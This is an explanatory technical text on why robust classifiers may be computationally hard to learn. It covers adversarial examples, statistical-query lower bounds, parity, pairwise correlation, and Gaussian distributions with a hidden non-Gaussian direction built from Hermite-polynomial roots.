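# Statistical-query lower bounds for learning robust classifiers on hidden-direction distributions

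## Adversarial examples and the possible reasons for them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier, a function that sorts inputs into categories, gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) uses the standard illustration, in which a neural network labels a picture of a panda correctly, then mislabels a second picture that looks identical to a human. Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect, so the attacker has to search for the change, usually by following the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input.

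Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also found that an image altered to fool one network often fools others, including networks with a different number of layers or a different training set. The weakness has persisted through several generations of models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues used attack techniques about a decade old to mislead GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2 with subtly altered images.

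*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early explanation, attributing adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. A linear classifier shows why this is plausible. Suppose it labels an input x with d coordinates by the sign of w·x, where the d weights in w are random and of typical size 1. The score w·x then has a typical size of about ‖x‖, the length of x. Moving x a distance t directly against w changes the score by t‖w‖, or roughly t√d, so a step of length about ‖x‖/√d flips the label. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and the step is about ‖x‖/388. Daniely and Mehalel proved that convolutional networks (the usual kind for images) with random weights also have adversarial examples at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, under mild conditions on the networks' shape, and that a single gradient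 step finds one.

These results concern networks with random weights, so they do not explain why training fails to produce a more robust classifier. That depends on whether such a classifier exists and how hard it is to find. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) framed the question this way in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* and argued that the obstacle could be computational.

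### Robust loss, robust classifiers and classification tasks

Inputs are points in d-dimensional space, there are two classes, 0 and 1, and some norm measures the size of a perturbation (the ordinary Euclidean length unless stated otherwise). Fix a perturbation size ε. The robust zero-one loss of a classifier f at a point x with label i is

$$\ell_\varepsilon(f,x,i) = 1 \ \text{ if } f(x+z)\neq i \text{ for some } z \text{ with } \|z\|\le\varepsilon, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

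The robust loss at a point is 1 if even one allowed perturbation causes an error, so it measures the worst case around each point. D0 and D1 are the distributions of inputs in the two classes. A classifier is (ε, δ)-robust for the pair (D0, D1) if its average robust loss is at most δ on each distribution. For a small fixed δ, the classifier's robust radius is the largest ε for which this holds. When ε is 0, the average robust loss is the ordinary classification error. The definition bounds the loss on each class separately because a classifier that always answers 0 is perfectly stable but gets every member of class 1 wrong.

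A one-dimensional example shows that a classifier can be accurate without being robust. Let class 0 be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and class 1 uniform on the interval from 3 to 4. A threshold at 1.2 makes no ordinary errors. But perturbations of size ε = 0.5 can move every class-0 point above 0.7 across the threshold, so its robust loss on that class is 0.3. A threshold at 2 also makes no ordinary errors, and its robust loss at the same ε is zero.

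The same holds in any dimension. If f is (ε, δ)-robust, then the points on which it is reliably right form two sets, one holding at least a 1 − δ share of each class, and every point of one set lies more than 2ε from every point of the other (otherwise the midpoint between two such points would need both labels). Conversely, given two such sets more than 2ε apart, the rule "choose the label of the nearer set" is (ε, δ)-robust. So a robust classifier exists exactly when most of one class lies far enough from most of the other. Some authors count x + z as adversarial only if it has the same true label as x, but Bubeck and colleagues drop this condition.

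Learning enters with the next definition. A classification task is a family of pairs (D0, D1). The learner knows the family but not which pair it faces, receives n random examples from each class, and must output a classifier. The family matters: with only one possible pair there would be nothing to learn, since the right classifier could simply be written into the program. A task is (ε, δ)-robustly learnable with n examples if some learner, for every pair in the family, outputs an (ε, δ)-robust classifier with probability at least 2/3. (The 2/3 is arbitrary. Raising it to 1 − η multiplies the number of examples by a factor of order log(1/η).)

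A task is (ε, δ)-robustly feasible if every pair in the family has an (ε, δ)-robust classifier. Feasibility only guarantees that these classifiers exist. For example, suppose both intervals in the toy case are shifted along the line by the same unknown amount. The task is feasible because each position has its own good threshold. It is also trivial to learn, because a threshold halfway between one example of each class is robust at every radius below 0.5. In high dimensions, the difficulty might be in finding a robust classifier, even when one exists.

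### The explanations on offer

In May 2018 Bubeck and colleagues listed four mutually exclusive reasons why every known classification algorithm might be vulnerable:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding a robust classifier takes too much training data.
3. The data would suffice, but finding a robust classifier takes too much computation.
4. A good algorithm exists and nobody has found it yet.

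The argument that no robust classifier exists is geometric. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves that every classifier is vulnerable to small perturbations if a smooth generator produces the images from Gaussian random numbers. If the generator's output moves by at most L when its input moves by 1, and no class holds more than half the data, then over 80% of images lie within distance 2L of an image with a different label. A typical image, suitably scaled, has a length of around the square root of the number of random inputs, which can be far larger than 2L. But people classify images with few errors and seem untroubled by small perturbations, so Bubeck and colleagues suspect that L for real images is too large for the theorem to be very informative. Fawzi and colleagues similarly note that if human vision is robust, smooth generators with many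 random inputs cannot be the right model of natural images.

The main support for the data explanation comes from a model with two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one for each class. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) centred the clouds at opposite points ±θ of length about √d, where d is the dimension, and chose the spread so that one example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. To learn a classifier that withstands a fixed small change in every coordinate at once, any learner needs about √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. This gap is only polynomial in d, and Bubeck and colleagues showed that a number of examples proportional to d is always enough for this task if computing time is unlimited.

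More recent theory weakens the data explanation further. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that the worst-case number of examples over all data distributions is at most a constant factor larger for robust learning than for ordinary learning, whatever perturbations the adversary may use. This is consistent with the Gaussian result because Schmidt and colleagues picked distributions on which ordinary learning needs unusually few examples. In the worst case, learning a linear classifier, even without robustness, takes a number of examples proportional to d, more than the √d that robust learning needs on their distributions. The theorem doesn't address running time, and its learner, in its exact form, trains a separate classifier on each of the 2ⁿ subsets of a dataset of n examples.

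The remaining possible reason is computational. As far as Bubeck and colleagues knew, nobody had connected computation to adversarial examples before 2018. As evidence, they constructed a task on which ordinary learning is easy but robust learning is provably intractable for a broad class of algorithms.

The last possibility is that the right algorithm is still missing, and the evidence for it comes from past attempts at defence. In 2018 the best defence on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, classified fewer than half the images correctly under perturbations of around 0.01 per pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1), while ordinary networks classified more than 95% of clean images correctly. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 defended models from a public leaderboard. The most robust of them on CIFAR-10 reaches 75.28% accuracy under attack at a larger perturbation size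 of 8/255, or about 0.03. Its accuracy on clean images is 93.6%, nearly six points below the best undefended model. So the 2018 results were poor partly because better methods had not been found. It is harder to say how much of the remaining failure has the same cause, and the 75% may be too high, since it reflects only the perturbations that current attacks find. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that after a decade of work networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

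### The case the list had missed

In November 2018 the three authors, now joined by Yin Tat Lee, pointed out a gap in their own list, which separates the existence of a robust classifier from the computational difficulty of finding one but omits the time needed to run it. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) observed that a robust classifier might exist, and might even already be known, but take too long to evaluate on a given input to be useful. They proposed rewording the non-existence explanation as "no efficiently computable robust classifier exists".

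In one example, a classifier must tell truly random strings from the output of a cryptographic generator, which stretches a short random seed into a string twice as long. Such outputs are so rare among all strings that the two classes lie far apart, so a robust classifier exists. But if the generator is secure, no efficient algorithm can do much better than guessing.

That example relies on a cryptographic assumption, and even ordinary classification is hard in it. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, gave examples closer to practice, in which simple classifiers solve the task well but only more complex ones, in some cases exponentially more complex, are robust. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, built tasks that have efficient ordinary classifiers and robust classifiers,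 but none that are both efficient and robust. Their proof requires only functions that are hard to compute on a typical input, rather than cryptography. They also recast the list of explanations as five possible "worlds", one for each of the four original explanations and one for the missing case.

Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, studied simpler data that follow a Gaussian distribution exactly, and classifiers for which only a small share of the data lies near the boundary between the classes. For a fixed accuracy and a fixed bound on that share, their algorithm takes time polynomial in d to find a robust classifier that is also quick to run. Robust learning in this setting takes little more computation than ordinary learning. Any task where robust learning is much harder than ordinary learning must therefore depart from this setting, and the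 2018 construction does so with data that are very nearly Gaussian.

### The result and its publication

The theorem of May 2018 starts from two radii, a large one M and a small one ε. For any choice of the two there is a classification task in d dimensions with these properties:

- It is easy to learn without robustness. A linear classifier does the job, and a learner finds it in polynomial time from polynomially many examples.
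- It is robustly learnable from few examples. A number polynomial in d is enough to determine a classifier with robust radius M, if running time does not matter.
- It is exponentially hard to learn robustly by statistical queries, meaning requests for the average of some chosen bounded function over the data, each answered with a small error. A learner that sees the data only in this way needs exponentially many queries to become robust even at radius ε.

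Settling for less robustness therefore doesn't help, because even radius ε takes too many queries, although robustness at radius M is possible. More accurate answers don't help much either. The bound holds even when the error in each answer is exponentially small, and averages over a dataset of polynomial size are far less precise than that. ("Exponential" here means 2 raised to some fixed power of d, and that power may be less than 1.) The linear classifier succeeds because one coordinate reveals the label, but the margin is so small that a perturbation of size ε can erase it.

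The theorem requires no unproven assumption, but it covers only statistical-query learners. Bubeck and colleagues note that most known learning algorithms are of this kind, and they believe the task is hard for the others too.

The conference version, *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2019), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in June 2019. It added Lee as an author and introduced a second task, a cryptographic construction that rules out every efficient learner under a standard assumption from number theory. It also replaced the constant robust radius M in the main theorem with one that grows with the dimension d, as (log d)^0.49. This growth is very slow: at the 150,528 dimensions of the colour image above, the radius would be about 3.4, ignoring constants, while a typical data point has length of about 388.

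## Statistical queries and how a task is shown to be hard for them

Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, restricted learners to statistical queries in order to find algorithms that tolerate wrong labels. Theorists have since used the restriction mostly to prove that whole families of algorithms must fail, because it is much easier to determine how much a learner can find out from averages than to reason about every possible program.

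### The oracle

In Kearns's original version, the learner names a yes-or-no property of a labelled example. An oracle (an imagined device that answers queries) returns the probability that a random example has the property, up to an allowed error. Bubeck and colleagues use a form suited to two classes. A query is a function h that gives each input a number between 0 and 1, and the oracle returns two numbers u and v with

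$$|u - E_{D_0}[h]| \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad |v - E_{D_1}[h]| \le \tau.$$

Here E with the subscript D0 means the average over class 0, and likewise for class 1, and τ is the tolerance. For example, let h be 1 on inputs whose first coordinate exceeds 0.5, and 0 elsewhere. If h is 1 on 30% of class 0 and 60% of class 1, and τ is 0.01, the oracle may return any u from 0.29 to 0.31 and any v from 0.59 to 0.61.

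When the two classes are equally common, this form and Kearns's differ by at most a constant factor in the tolerance. The probability that a labelled example has some property is the mean of that property's probabilities in the two classes. Conversely, a labelled query that counts only class-0 examples returns half of class 0's average.

The learner may choose each query based on earlier answers and may do unlimited computation between queries. The lower bounds concern only the number of queries and their tolerance, so they limit what a learner can find out regardless of its computing power.

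Anyone with data can simulate the oracle by averaging h over a sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sample averages, an average over n independent examples misses the true value by more than τ with probability at most 2exp(−2nτ²). For τ = 0.001, about 2.65 million examples bring this below 1%. A learner that makes T queries can draw a fresh batch for each, which takes about T/τ² examples in all. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) gives the exact count, which has an extra factor of order log T so that all T answers are right at once. The batches have to be fresh because a later query may depend on earlier answers, and therefore on the examples used to compute them. If the learner fixes all its queries in advance, one batch of about (log T)/τ² examples is enough for all of them.

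Any efficient statistical-query learner therefore gives an efficient ordinary learner that also tolerates noise. Suppose noise flips each label, written as +1 or −1, with probability η below one half. Any query splits into a part that ignores the label and a part of the form "label times g(x)". The flips don't change the average of the first part, but they multiply the average of the second by 1 − 2η. A learner that knows η can divide by this factor to recover the original average. At η = 0.4 the factor is 0.2, so the learner needs answers five times as accurate and about 25 times as many examples.

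### Which algorithms fit

An algorithm fits the statistical-query model if it uses the data only to estimate averages. Moment methods estimate the averages of products of coordinates, such as x₁x₂x₃, and solve for the unknown parameters. Spectral methods such as principal component analysis need the averages of all products of two coordinates, 5,050 of them when d is 100, and then compute eigenvectors without using the data again. Queries must be bounded, so the learner first cuts off coordinates at some size B and rescales the products to lie between 0 and 1. For products of two coordinates, undoing the rescaling multiplies the error in each answer by 2B².

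Convex optimisation fits the statistical-query model because the gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients on single examples. The learner estimates this average one coordinate at a time, then takes a step. Logistic regression and support vector machines can work this way. Reyzin notes that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples per step, fits only in a noisy variant. *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques* (Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2013) adds local search, simulated annealing, k-means clustering and expectation maximisation.

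Kearns gives an example in which the learner gets nearly all the information it needs from queries. The inputs are uniform on a sphere, and the label indicates which side of a hidden plane through the centre the input lies on. The error rate of any guessed plane is the angle between its normal and the true normal, divided by π. So a learner can query the error rates of d guessed planes with linearly independent normals, convert the answers into angles, and solve for the hidden plane.

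Other algorithms need changes to fit the statistical-query model. One of them, by Haussler, learns which of many yes-or-no variables must all be true for an example to be positive. It strikes out a variable as soon as that variable is false in a single positive example. Because the rule relies on individual examples, one wrong label can ruin it. Kearns's version estimates how often each variable is false among the positive examples and strikes it out only if the estimate passes a small threshold. The sample size it needs grows as the cube of the number of relevant variables, instead of linearly as in the original. When people say that most learning algorithms are statistical-query algorithms, they often mean that a counterpart of this kind exists.

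Nearest neighbour classification is an exception. It gives a new point the label of the closest training example, so its output depends on where individual examples lie. In high dimensions averages are a poor substitute, because the share of the data near any one point is usually far below the tolerance. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, is another exception when done modulo 2. In 2013 it was the only algorithm Feldman and colleagues knew of with no statistical counterpart. Reyzin's later list also includes variants of hashing and bucketing, and Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2024) cite a lattice-based method in *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions*.

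### Parity: a class that averages cannot find

Kearns already had an example of a class that is easy to learn from examples and impossible to learn efficiently from statistical queries. The inputs are strings of d bits, all equally likely. The label is the parity of the bits in an unknown subset S: 0 if the number of ones in S is even, and 1 if it is odd. With S consisting of the first and third bits, the string 101 has label 0 and the string 100 has label 1. The learner knows everything except S, for which there are 2^d possibilities. (The empty subset is a degenerate case, since class 1 is then empty, and makes no difference to the count.)

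Let χ_S(x) be +1 if x has label 0 and −1 if it has label 1. The class-0 distribution gives each string 1 + χ_S(x) times its probability under the uniform distribution, so it doubles the even strings and removes the odd ones. The class-1 distribution does the reverse. Averages of a query h are therefore

$$E_{D_0}[h] = E[h] + \hat h(S), \qquad E_{D_1}[h] = E[h] - \hat h(S), \qquad \hat h(S) = E[h\,\chi_S],$$

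where E without a subscript is the average over all strings. The learner already knows E[h], so the single number ĥ(S) carries everything the query can reveal about S.

The 2^d functions χ_S behave like perpendicular unit vectors. Each has an average square of 1, and the product of two different ones averages to 0. Parseval's identity, which is Pythagoras's theorem for functions, then gives

$$\sum_S \hat h(S)^2 = E[h^2] \le 1.$$

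Each subset S with |ĥ(S)| > τ contributes more than τ² to this total, so there are at most 1/τ² such subsets. *Characterizing SQ-learnability* (Blum, 2022) gives this version of the argument. In his own proof, Kearns computes how much the answer to a fixed query varies over a random choice of S, and gets a bound of 1/(4τ²).

A query can test a single guess by letting h be 1 on strings with even parity on the guessed subset and 0 on the others. The two averages are then 1 and 0 if the guess is right, and both 1/2 if it is wrong. A query can also test many guesses together, but by Parseval's identity the squared gaps between the two averages, summed over all guesses, total at most 1. If a query tests a million guesses equally, each gap is at most 0.001.

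Suppose the oracle answers every query with E[h] for both classes, as if each class were uniform over all strings. This is a legitimate answer unless |ĥ(S)| > τ, which happens for at most 1/τ² subsets per query. With d = 100 and τ = 0.001, there are about 10³⁰ subsets and each query rules out at most 10⁶, so the learner needs about 10²⁴ queries. Choosing the queries adaptively doesn't help, because the learner gets the same answers, and so makes the same queries, for every S not yet ruled out.

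The hardness depends on the tolerance. With exact answers, one query would be enough, because the learner could choose an h with a different coefficient ĥ(S) for every subset and identify S from the answer. The differences between those coefficients would be exponentially small, so any realistic error would hide them.

A learner that makes far fewer than 10²⁴ queries therefore ends up with the same classifier for nearly all subsets S. If f is this classifier, with outputs +1 and −1, its accuracy for a given S is 1/2 + f̂(S)/2, so an accuracy of 51% requires f̂(S) to be at least 0.02. By Parseval's identity again, at most 2,500 of the 10³⁰ subsets meet this requirement.

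Gaussian elimination, by contrast, finds S from slightly more than d labelled examples, so a task that is hard for statistical-query algorithms can still be easy for others.

*Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* (Blum, Furst and colleagues, 1994) extended the argument from parities to any class of functions. The bound depends on how many nearly uncorrelated functions the class contains. Let N be the largest number such that the class has N functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/N in absolute value. Reyzin states the bound as at least (Nτ² − 1)/2 queries of tolerance τ. For parities of 100 bits, where N is 2¹⁰⁰, this is about 6 × 10²³ queries at τ = 0.001, in line with the direct count.

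A small N also means that few queries are enough to find a function that predicts the labels slightly better or worse than chance. The learner takes a largest set of nearly uncorrelated functions and queries how well each one predicts the labels. At least one must differ from chance, since otherwise the target could be added to make a larger set. The same count shows that small decision trees, a much more ordinary class, are hard to learn. A decision tree with n nodes can compute the parity of about log n bits, and there are so many ways to choose those bits that no efficient statistical-query learner exists for the class.

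### Pairwise correlation

Blum and colleagues keep the distribution of the inputs fixed and let the labelling vary. In the robust task, the inputs follow different distributions in the two classes, and these distributions depend on unknown directions. The task therefore requires the more general framework of Feldman and colleagues, which works for any family of distributions.

It starts with a reference distribution R, which plays the part that the uniform distribution played for parities. Let r be its density, and let P be another distribution with density p. The ratio p/r − 1 measures how much more or less common each point is under P than under R. For any query h,

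$$E_P[h] - E_R[h] = E_R\!\left[\left(\tfrac{p}{r} - 1\right) h\right].$$

So a query can tell P from R only to the extent that h lines up with this relative deviation. The pairwise correlation of two distributions P and Q, with densities p and q, measures how far their deviations line up with each other:

$$\chi_R(P,Q) = E_R\!\left[\left(\tfrac{p}{r}-1\right)\left(\tfrac{q}{r}-1\right)\right] = \int \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{r(x)}\,dx \;-\; 1.$$

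Reyzin works through a case with strings of three bits. P is uniform on the strings whose second bit is 1, Q is uniform on the strings whose last two bits differ, and R is uniform on all eight. The first bit plays no role, which leaves four equally likely cases:

| Last two bits | Deviation of P | Deviation of Q | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 01 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 10 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
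| 11 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The products average to 0, so P and Q have no pairwise correlation, although each is very different from R. The correlation of P with itself is 1. (Statisticians know this self-correlation as the chi-squared distance between P and R.)

Now take a family U of distributions. Suppose that each member's correlation with itself is at most α, and that any two different members have a correlation of at most β in size. How many members can one query h tell apart from R? Call that number a, and write g₁, …, g_a for the relative deviations of those members. Each member shifts the average of h by more than τ, up or down. Let sᵢ be +1 or −1 according to the direction of the shift. Adding up the sizes of the shifts gives

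$$a\tau \;<\; E_R\Big[h \sum_i s_i g_i\Big] \;\le\; \sqrt{E_R\Big[\big(\textstyle\sum_i s_i g_i\big)^2\Big]} \;\le\; \sqrt{a\alpha + a(a-1)\beta}.$$

The second step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, together with the fact that h never exceeds 1. The third multiplies out the square, which has a terms of size at most α and a(a − 1) terms of size at most β. Squaring both ends and solving for a shows that a is at most α/(τ² − β), provided τ² is larger than β. To rule out the whole family, a learner needs about

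$$\frac{|U|\,(\tau^2 - \beta)}{\alpha}$$

queries, where |U| is the number of members. (The bound in Feldman and colleagues has α − β in the denominator, which makes it slightly larger.) For parities α is 1 and β is 0, which gives back the earlier count of 1/τ² subsets per query. In the two-class setting each member is a pair of distributions, and a query might detect either one, so the bound drops by a factor of 2.

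Consider a made-up family with 10³⁰ members, α = 100 and β = 10⁻⁸. At a tolerance of 0.001, each query rules out about 10⁸ members, so the learner needs about 10²² queries. At a tolerance of 0.0001, τ² equals β and the argument no longer gives a bound. β therefore limits how accurate the answers can be before the argument fails. For the bound to hold against exponentially accurate queries, the correlations between the family's members must be exponentially small.

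Reducing α, by contrast, has little effect on the tolerance. α appears only in the denominator, so a family can still be hard when its members differ greatly from the reference distribution, as long as they differ in unrelated ways and there are enough of them. This is useful for robustness because the two classes can then lie far apart.

### From uninformative answers to a useless classifier

The rest of the proof follows the parity argument. The oracle answers every query with the average over R, for both classes. If the number of queries is well below the bound, then for a member of the family chosen at random, every answer will almost certainly be within the tolerance. The answers are then valid for that member, even if R is not in the family and the learner is given that fact. Randomised learners do no better, since the argument applies separately to each outcome of their coin flips.

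The learner must output a classifier f, which is the same for every member that is still possible. We can treat f as one more query, whose average over a class is the share of that class that f labels 1. For all but a few members, this share is within τ of the average of f over R in both classes, so the two shares differ by at most 2τ. The error on class 0 is the share of class 0 that f labels 1, and the error on class 1 is one minus the share of class 1 that f labels 1. The two errors therefore add up to at least 1 − 2τ.

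With a tolerance of 0.001, the average accuracy over the two classes is at most 50.1%, which rules out a classifier that errs on no more than 1% of each class. It also rules out a robust classifier at any radius, because a robust classifier must at least be right on the unperturbed inputs. This argument alone gives the same hardness for ordinary learning as for robust learning, so Bubeck and colleagues add a label-revealing coordinate to separate the two.

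The oracle's errors can be adversarial, hiding exactly what the learner is looking for as long as they stay within the tolerance, while errors in real samples are random. Feldman and colleagues therefore consider a second oracle, which draws a fresh random example for each query, applies a yes-or-no function to it and returns the true result. They show that a learner that uses n of this oracle's answers can be replaced by one that makes n tolerance queries, each about as accurate as an average over n examples, with only a small loss in its chance of success. Lower bounds for the adversarial oracle therefore also apply, with some loss, to the second oracle.

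Each example must be fresh, because a learner that could make many queries about the same example could read it out bit by bit and would then have ordinary access to the data. The model's essential restriction is therefore on how much a learner can extract from any single example. Replacing adversarial errors with random ones makes much less difference.

Some evidence also suggests that these bounds track how hard problems really are. The main application in Feldman and colleagues is a version of the planted clique problem, in which someone links every pair of vertices in a hidden group within a random graph, and the task is to find the group. With n vertices, known methods succeed in polynomial time once the group has about √n members, and decades of work have not lowered that threshold. The statistical-query bound becomes superpolynomial just below this size, where it matches the running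 time of the fastest known algorithm, roughly n^(log n). The proof uses the average correlation over large subfamilies instead of the worst pair, because a few pairs of hidden groups overlap heavily while most barely overlap. Bubeck and colleagues can use pairwise correlations because they choose a family in which every two members are nearly uncorrelated.

Parity would be a weak example for robust learning. Flipping one bit of S changes the label and moves the input by a distance of 1, so the robust radius stays below 1/2 however large d is. A typical string of 100 bits has a Euclidean norm of about 7, and the radius becomes smaller relative to the norm as d grows. Gaussian elimination would also solve the task. Bubeck and colleagues wanted classes that are further apart and have no such algebraic shortcut, and they used the standard Gaussian as their reference distribution.

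## A Gaussian with one unusual hidden direction

A standard Gaussian looks the same in every direction. If we change it along one direction and leave the perpendicular directions unchanged, it still looks Gaussian in almost every direction. In *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (2017), Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart turned this observation into a general method for proving statistical-query lower bounds. Bubeck and colleagues based their robust learning task on this method a year later.

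### The distribution and the search for its direction

The construction starts with a distribution A on the real line and a unit vector v in d-dimensional space. The hidden-direction distribution P_v follows A along v and a standard Gaussian in all perpendicular directions. To sample from it, draw a standard Gaussian point and replace its component along v with a draw from A. If A(·) also stands for the density of A, the density of P_v is

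$$P_v(x) = A(v\cdot x)\,\cdot\,\frac{\exp\!\left(-\|x-(v\cdot x)v\|^2/2\right)}{(2\pi)^{(d-1)/2}}.$$

The first factor is the density of A at v·x, the component of x along v. The second is the Gaussian density of the part of x orthogonal to v. The learner knows A but not v, so v is the hidden parameter, as the subset S was for parities. Different directions give different distributions, except that v and −v give the same one when A is symmetric about zero.

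Finding v from samples is called non-Gaussian component analysis. Blanchard and colleagues introduced the problem in 2006 to pick out interesting directions in high-dimensional data, and theorists now also use it to prove that other problems are hard. For example, *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) derives two lower bounds from it, one on how much data any method needs and one for statistical-query algorithms.

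An easier version of the problem, detection, is to decide whether the data come from P_v for some v or from a standard Gaussian. Anyone who can find v can also solve detection, by projecting fresh data onto v and checking whether the projections follow A. A proof that detection is hard therefore also shows that finding v is hard.

With unlimited time, both versions are easy. The obvious method, described in *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025), is to list enough directions to cover the sphere finely, project the data onto each, and run a one-dimensional test. Under mild conditions on A, a number of examples proportional to d is enough. But the list has about 2^O(d) directions, so the method takes exponential time.

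### Matching moments

A faster learner would look for an average that reveals v. The natural ones to try first are the moments, which are the averages of x, x², x³ and so on. If A had a mean of 0.5, the data would have mean 0.5v, and one query per coordinate would reveal v. If A had mean 0 but variance 2, principal component analysis would find v as the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix. To hide v, A has to match the standard Gaussian on these averages. A distribution matches m moments if its averages of x, x², …, x^m all equal the Gaussian's.

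Matching distributions can be quite different. For example, law A puts weight 1/2 on each of −1 and 1, while law B puts weight 2/3 on 0 and 1/6 on each of −√3 and √3.

| Average of | x | x² | x³ | x⁴ | x⁵ | x⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| Law A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Law B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 9 |

Law A matches the Gaussian's first three moments and law B matches its first five, so the two laws agree on the first three. But their closest points, 1 and √3, are 0.73 apart.

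Suppose class 0 follows A along v and class 1 follows B. Someone who knows v can classify every point correctly by computing v·x and checking which of the five values it equals. A perturbation of length ε changes v·x by at most ε, so a classifier that picks the nearest of the five values has a robust radius of about 0.36, half the gap.

Someone who doesn't know v has to try other directions. Let u be a unit vector and let t = u·v be its overlap with the hidden direction. The component of a class-0 point along u is ta + √(1−t²)g, where a is a draw from A and g is an independent standard Gaussian. Its first three moments are exactly Gaussian, and its fourth is

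$$E\big[(ta+\sqrt{1-t^2}\,g)^4\big] = t^4 + 6t^2(1-t^2) + 3(1-t^2)^2 = 3 - 2t^4.$$

Along v, where t = 1, the fourth moment is 1 instead of 3, which is easy to detect. But in 1,000 dimensions, a random direction has t² of about 1/1000, and the fourth moment differs from 3 by only about 2 millionths. The fourth power of a standard Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 9.8, so a learner would need to average about 24 trillion examples to reduce the random error to the size of this difference. Class 1's hidden direction is even harder to detect. Its fourth moment is 3 in every direction, and its sixth is 15 − 6t⁶, which differs from 15 by about 6 billionths in a random direction.

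If a law matches the first m moments and the next one differs, the first deviation along u is proportional to t^(m+1). For a random direction, t is about 1/√d, so each additional matched moment shrinks this deviation by a factor of about √d.

### Choosing the points

Laws A and B belong to a sequence of laws whose points are the roots of the Hermite polynomials. These polynomials, He₁, He₂, He₃, He₄, …, are x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x, x⁴ − 6x² + 3, …. Their defining property is that, under the standard Gaussian, the average of He_n times any polynomial of lower degree is zero. The points of A are the roots of He₂, which are ±1, and the points of B are the roots of He₃, which are 0 and ±√3.

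Gauss–Hermite quadrature, a method for computing integrals numerically, assigns weights to the n roots of He_n so that the resulting law matches 2n − 1 moments. To see why this is possible, take any polynomial p of degree at most 2n − 1 and divide it by He_n:

$$p = q\cdot He_n + r, \qquad \text{with } q \text{ and } r \text{ of degree below } n.$$

The Gaussian average of q·He_n is zero, so p and r have the same Gaussian average. They also take the same values at the roots of He_n, where q·He_n vanishes. It is therefore enough to choose weights that give the right average for every polynomial of degree below n. These weights satisfy n linear equations in n unknowns, which always have a solution. The weights are also positive. For each root, there is a polynomial of degree n − 1 that vanishes at all the other roots. The square of this polynomial has a positive Gaussian average, and only the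 chosen root contributes to the weighted sum that gives this average, so that root's weight must be positive.

Bubeck and colleagues use the roots of one Hermite polynomial for class 0 and those of the next for class 1. The roots of consecutive polynomials alternate along the line and never coincide, but they get closer as their number grows:

| Points in the two laws | Moments that both match | Smallest distance |
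|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 0.73 |
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| 4 and 5 | 7 | 0.52 |
| 10 and 11 | 19 | 0.33 |

Bubeck and colleagues prove that the distance is at least a constant times 1/√m when the distributions match m moments. The derivative of He_(n+1) is a multiple of He_n, so He_(n+1) has its peaks and troughs at the roots of He_n. The distance between the two sets of roots therefore depends on how quickly He_(n+1) can rise from a root to a peak. When multiplied by a suitable bell-shaped factor, He_(n+1) satisfies an equation like that of a vibrating spring and never oscillates faster than a sine wave of frequency about √n. Such a wave rises from zero to its peak over a distance of order 1/√n. A similar comparison bounds the distance from a peak back down to a root.

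### Smoothing the points

A law on isolated points causes trouble for the 2017 proof, which needs a finite chi-squared distance between A and the standard Gaussian N. This distance is the pairwise correlation of A with itself, and in terms of densities it is

$$\chi^2(A,N) = \int \frac{A(x)^2}{G(x)}\,dx - 1,$$

where G is the density of N. A law on isolated points is a limit of densities with ever thinner and taller spikes. A spike of width w has a height of about 1/w, so its square has an integral of about 1/w, which grows without limit as w shrinks.

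We fix this by blurring the points slightly. We draw x from the discrete law and y independently from a standard Gaussian, and use √(1−δ)·x + √δ·y for some small δ. Like x, this sum has the same first 2n − 1 moments as a standard Gaussian. Expanding its j-th power shows that its j-th moment depends only on the first j moments of x and of y. For j ≤ 2n − 1, that moment is therefore the same as if x were a standard Gaussian. In that case the sum would also be a standard Gaussian, because the variances 1 − δ and δ add up to 1.

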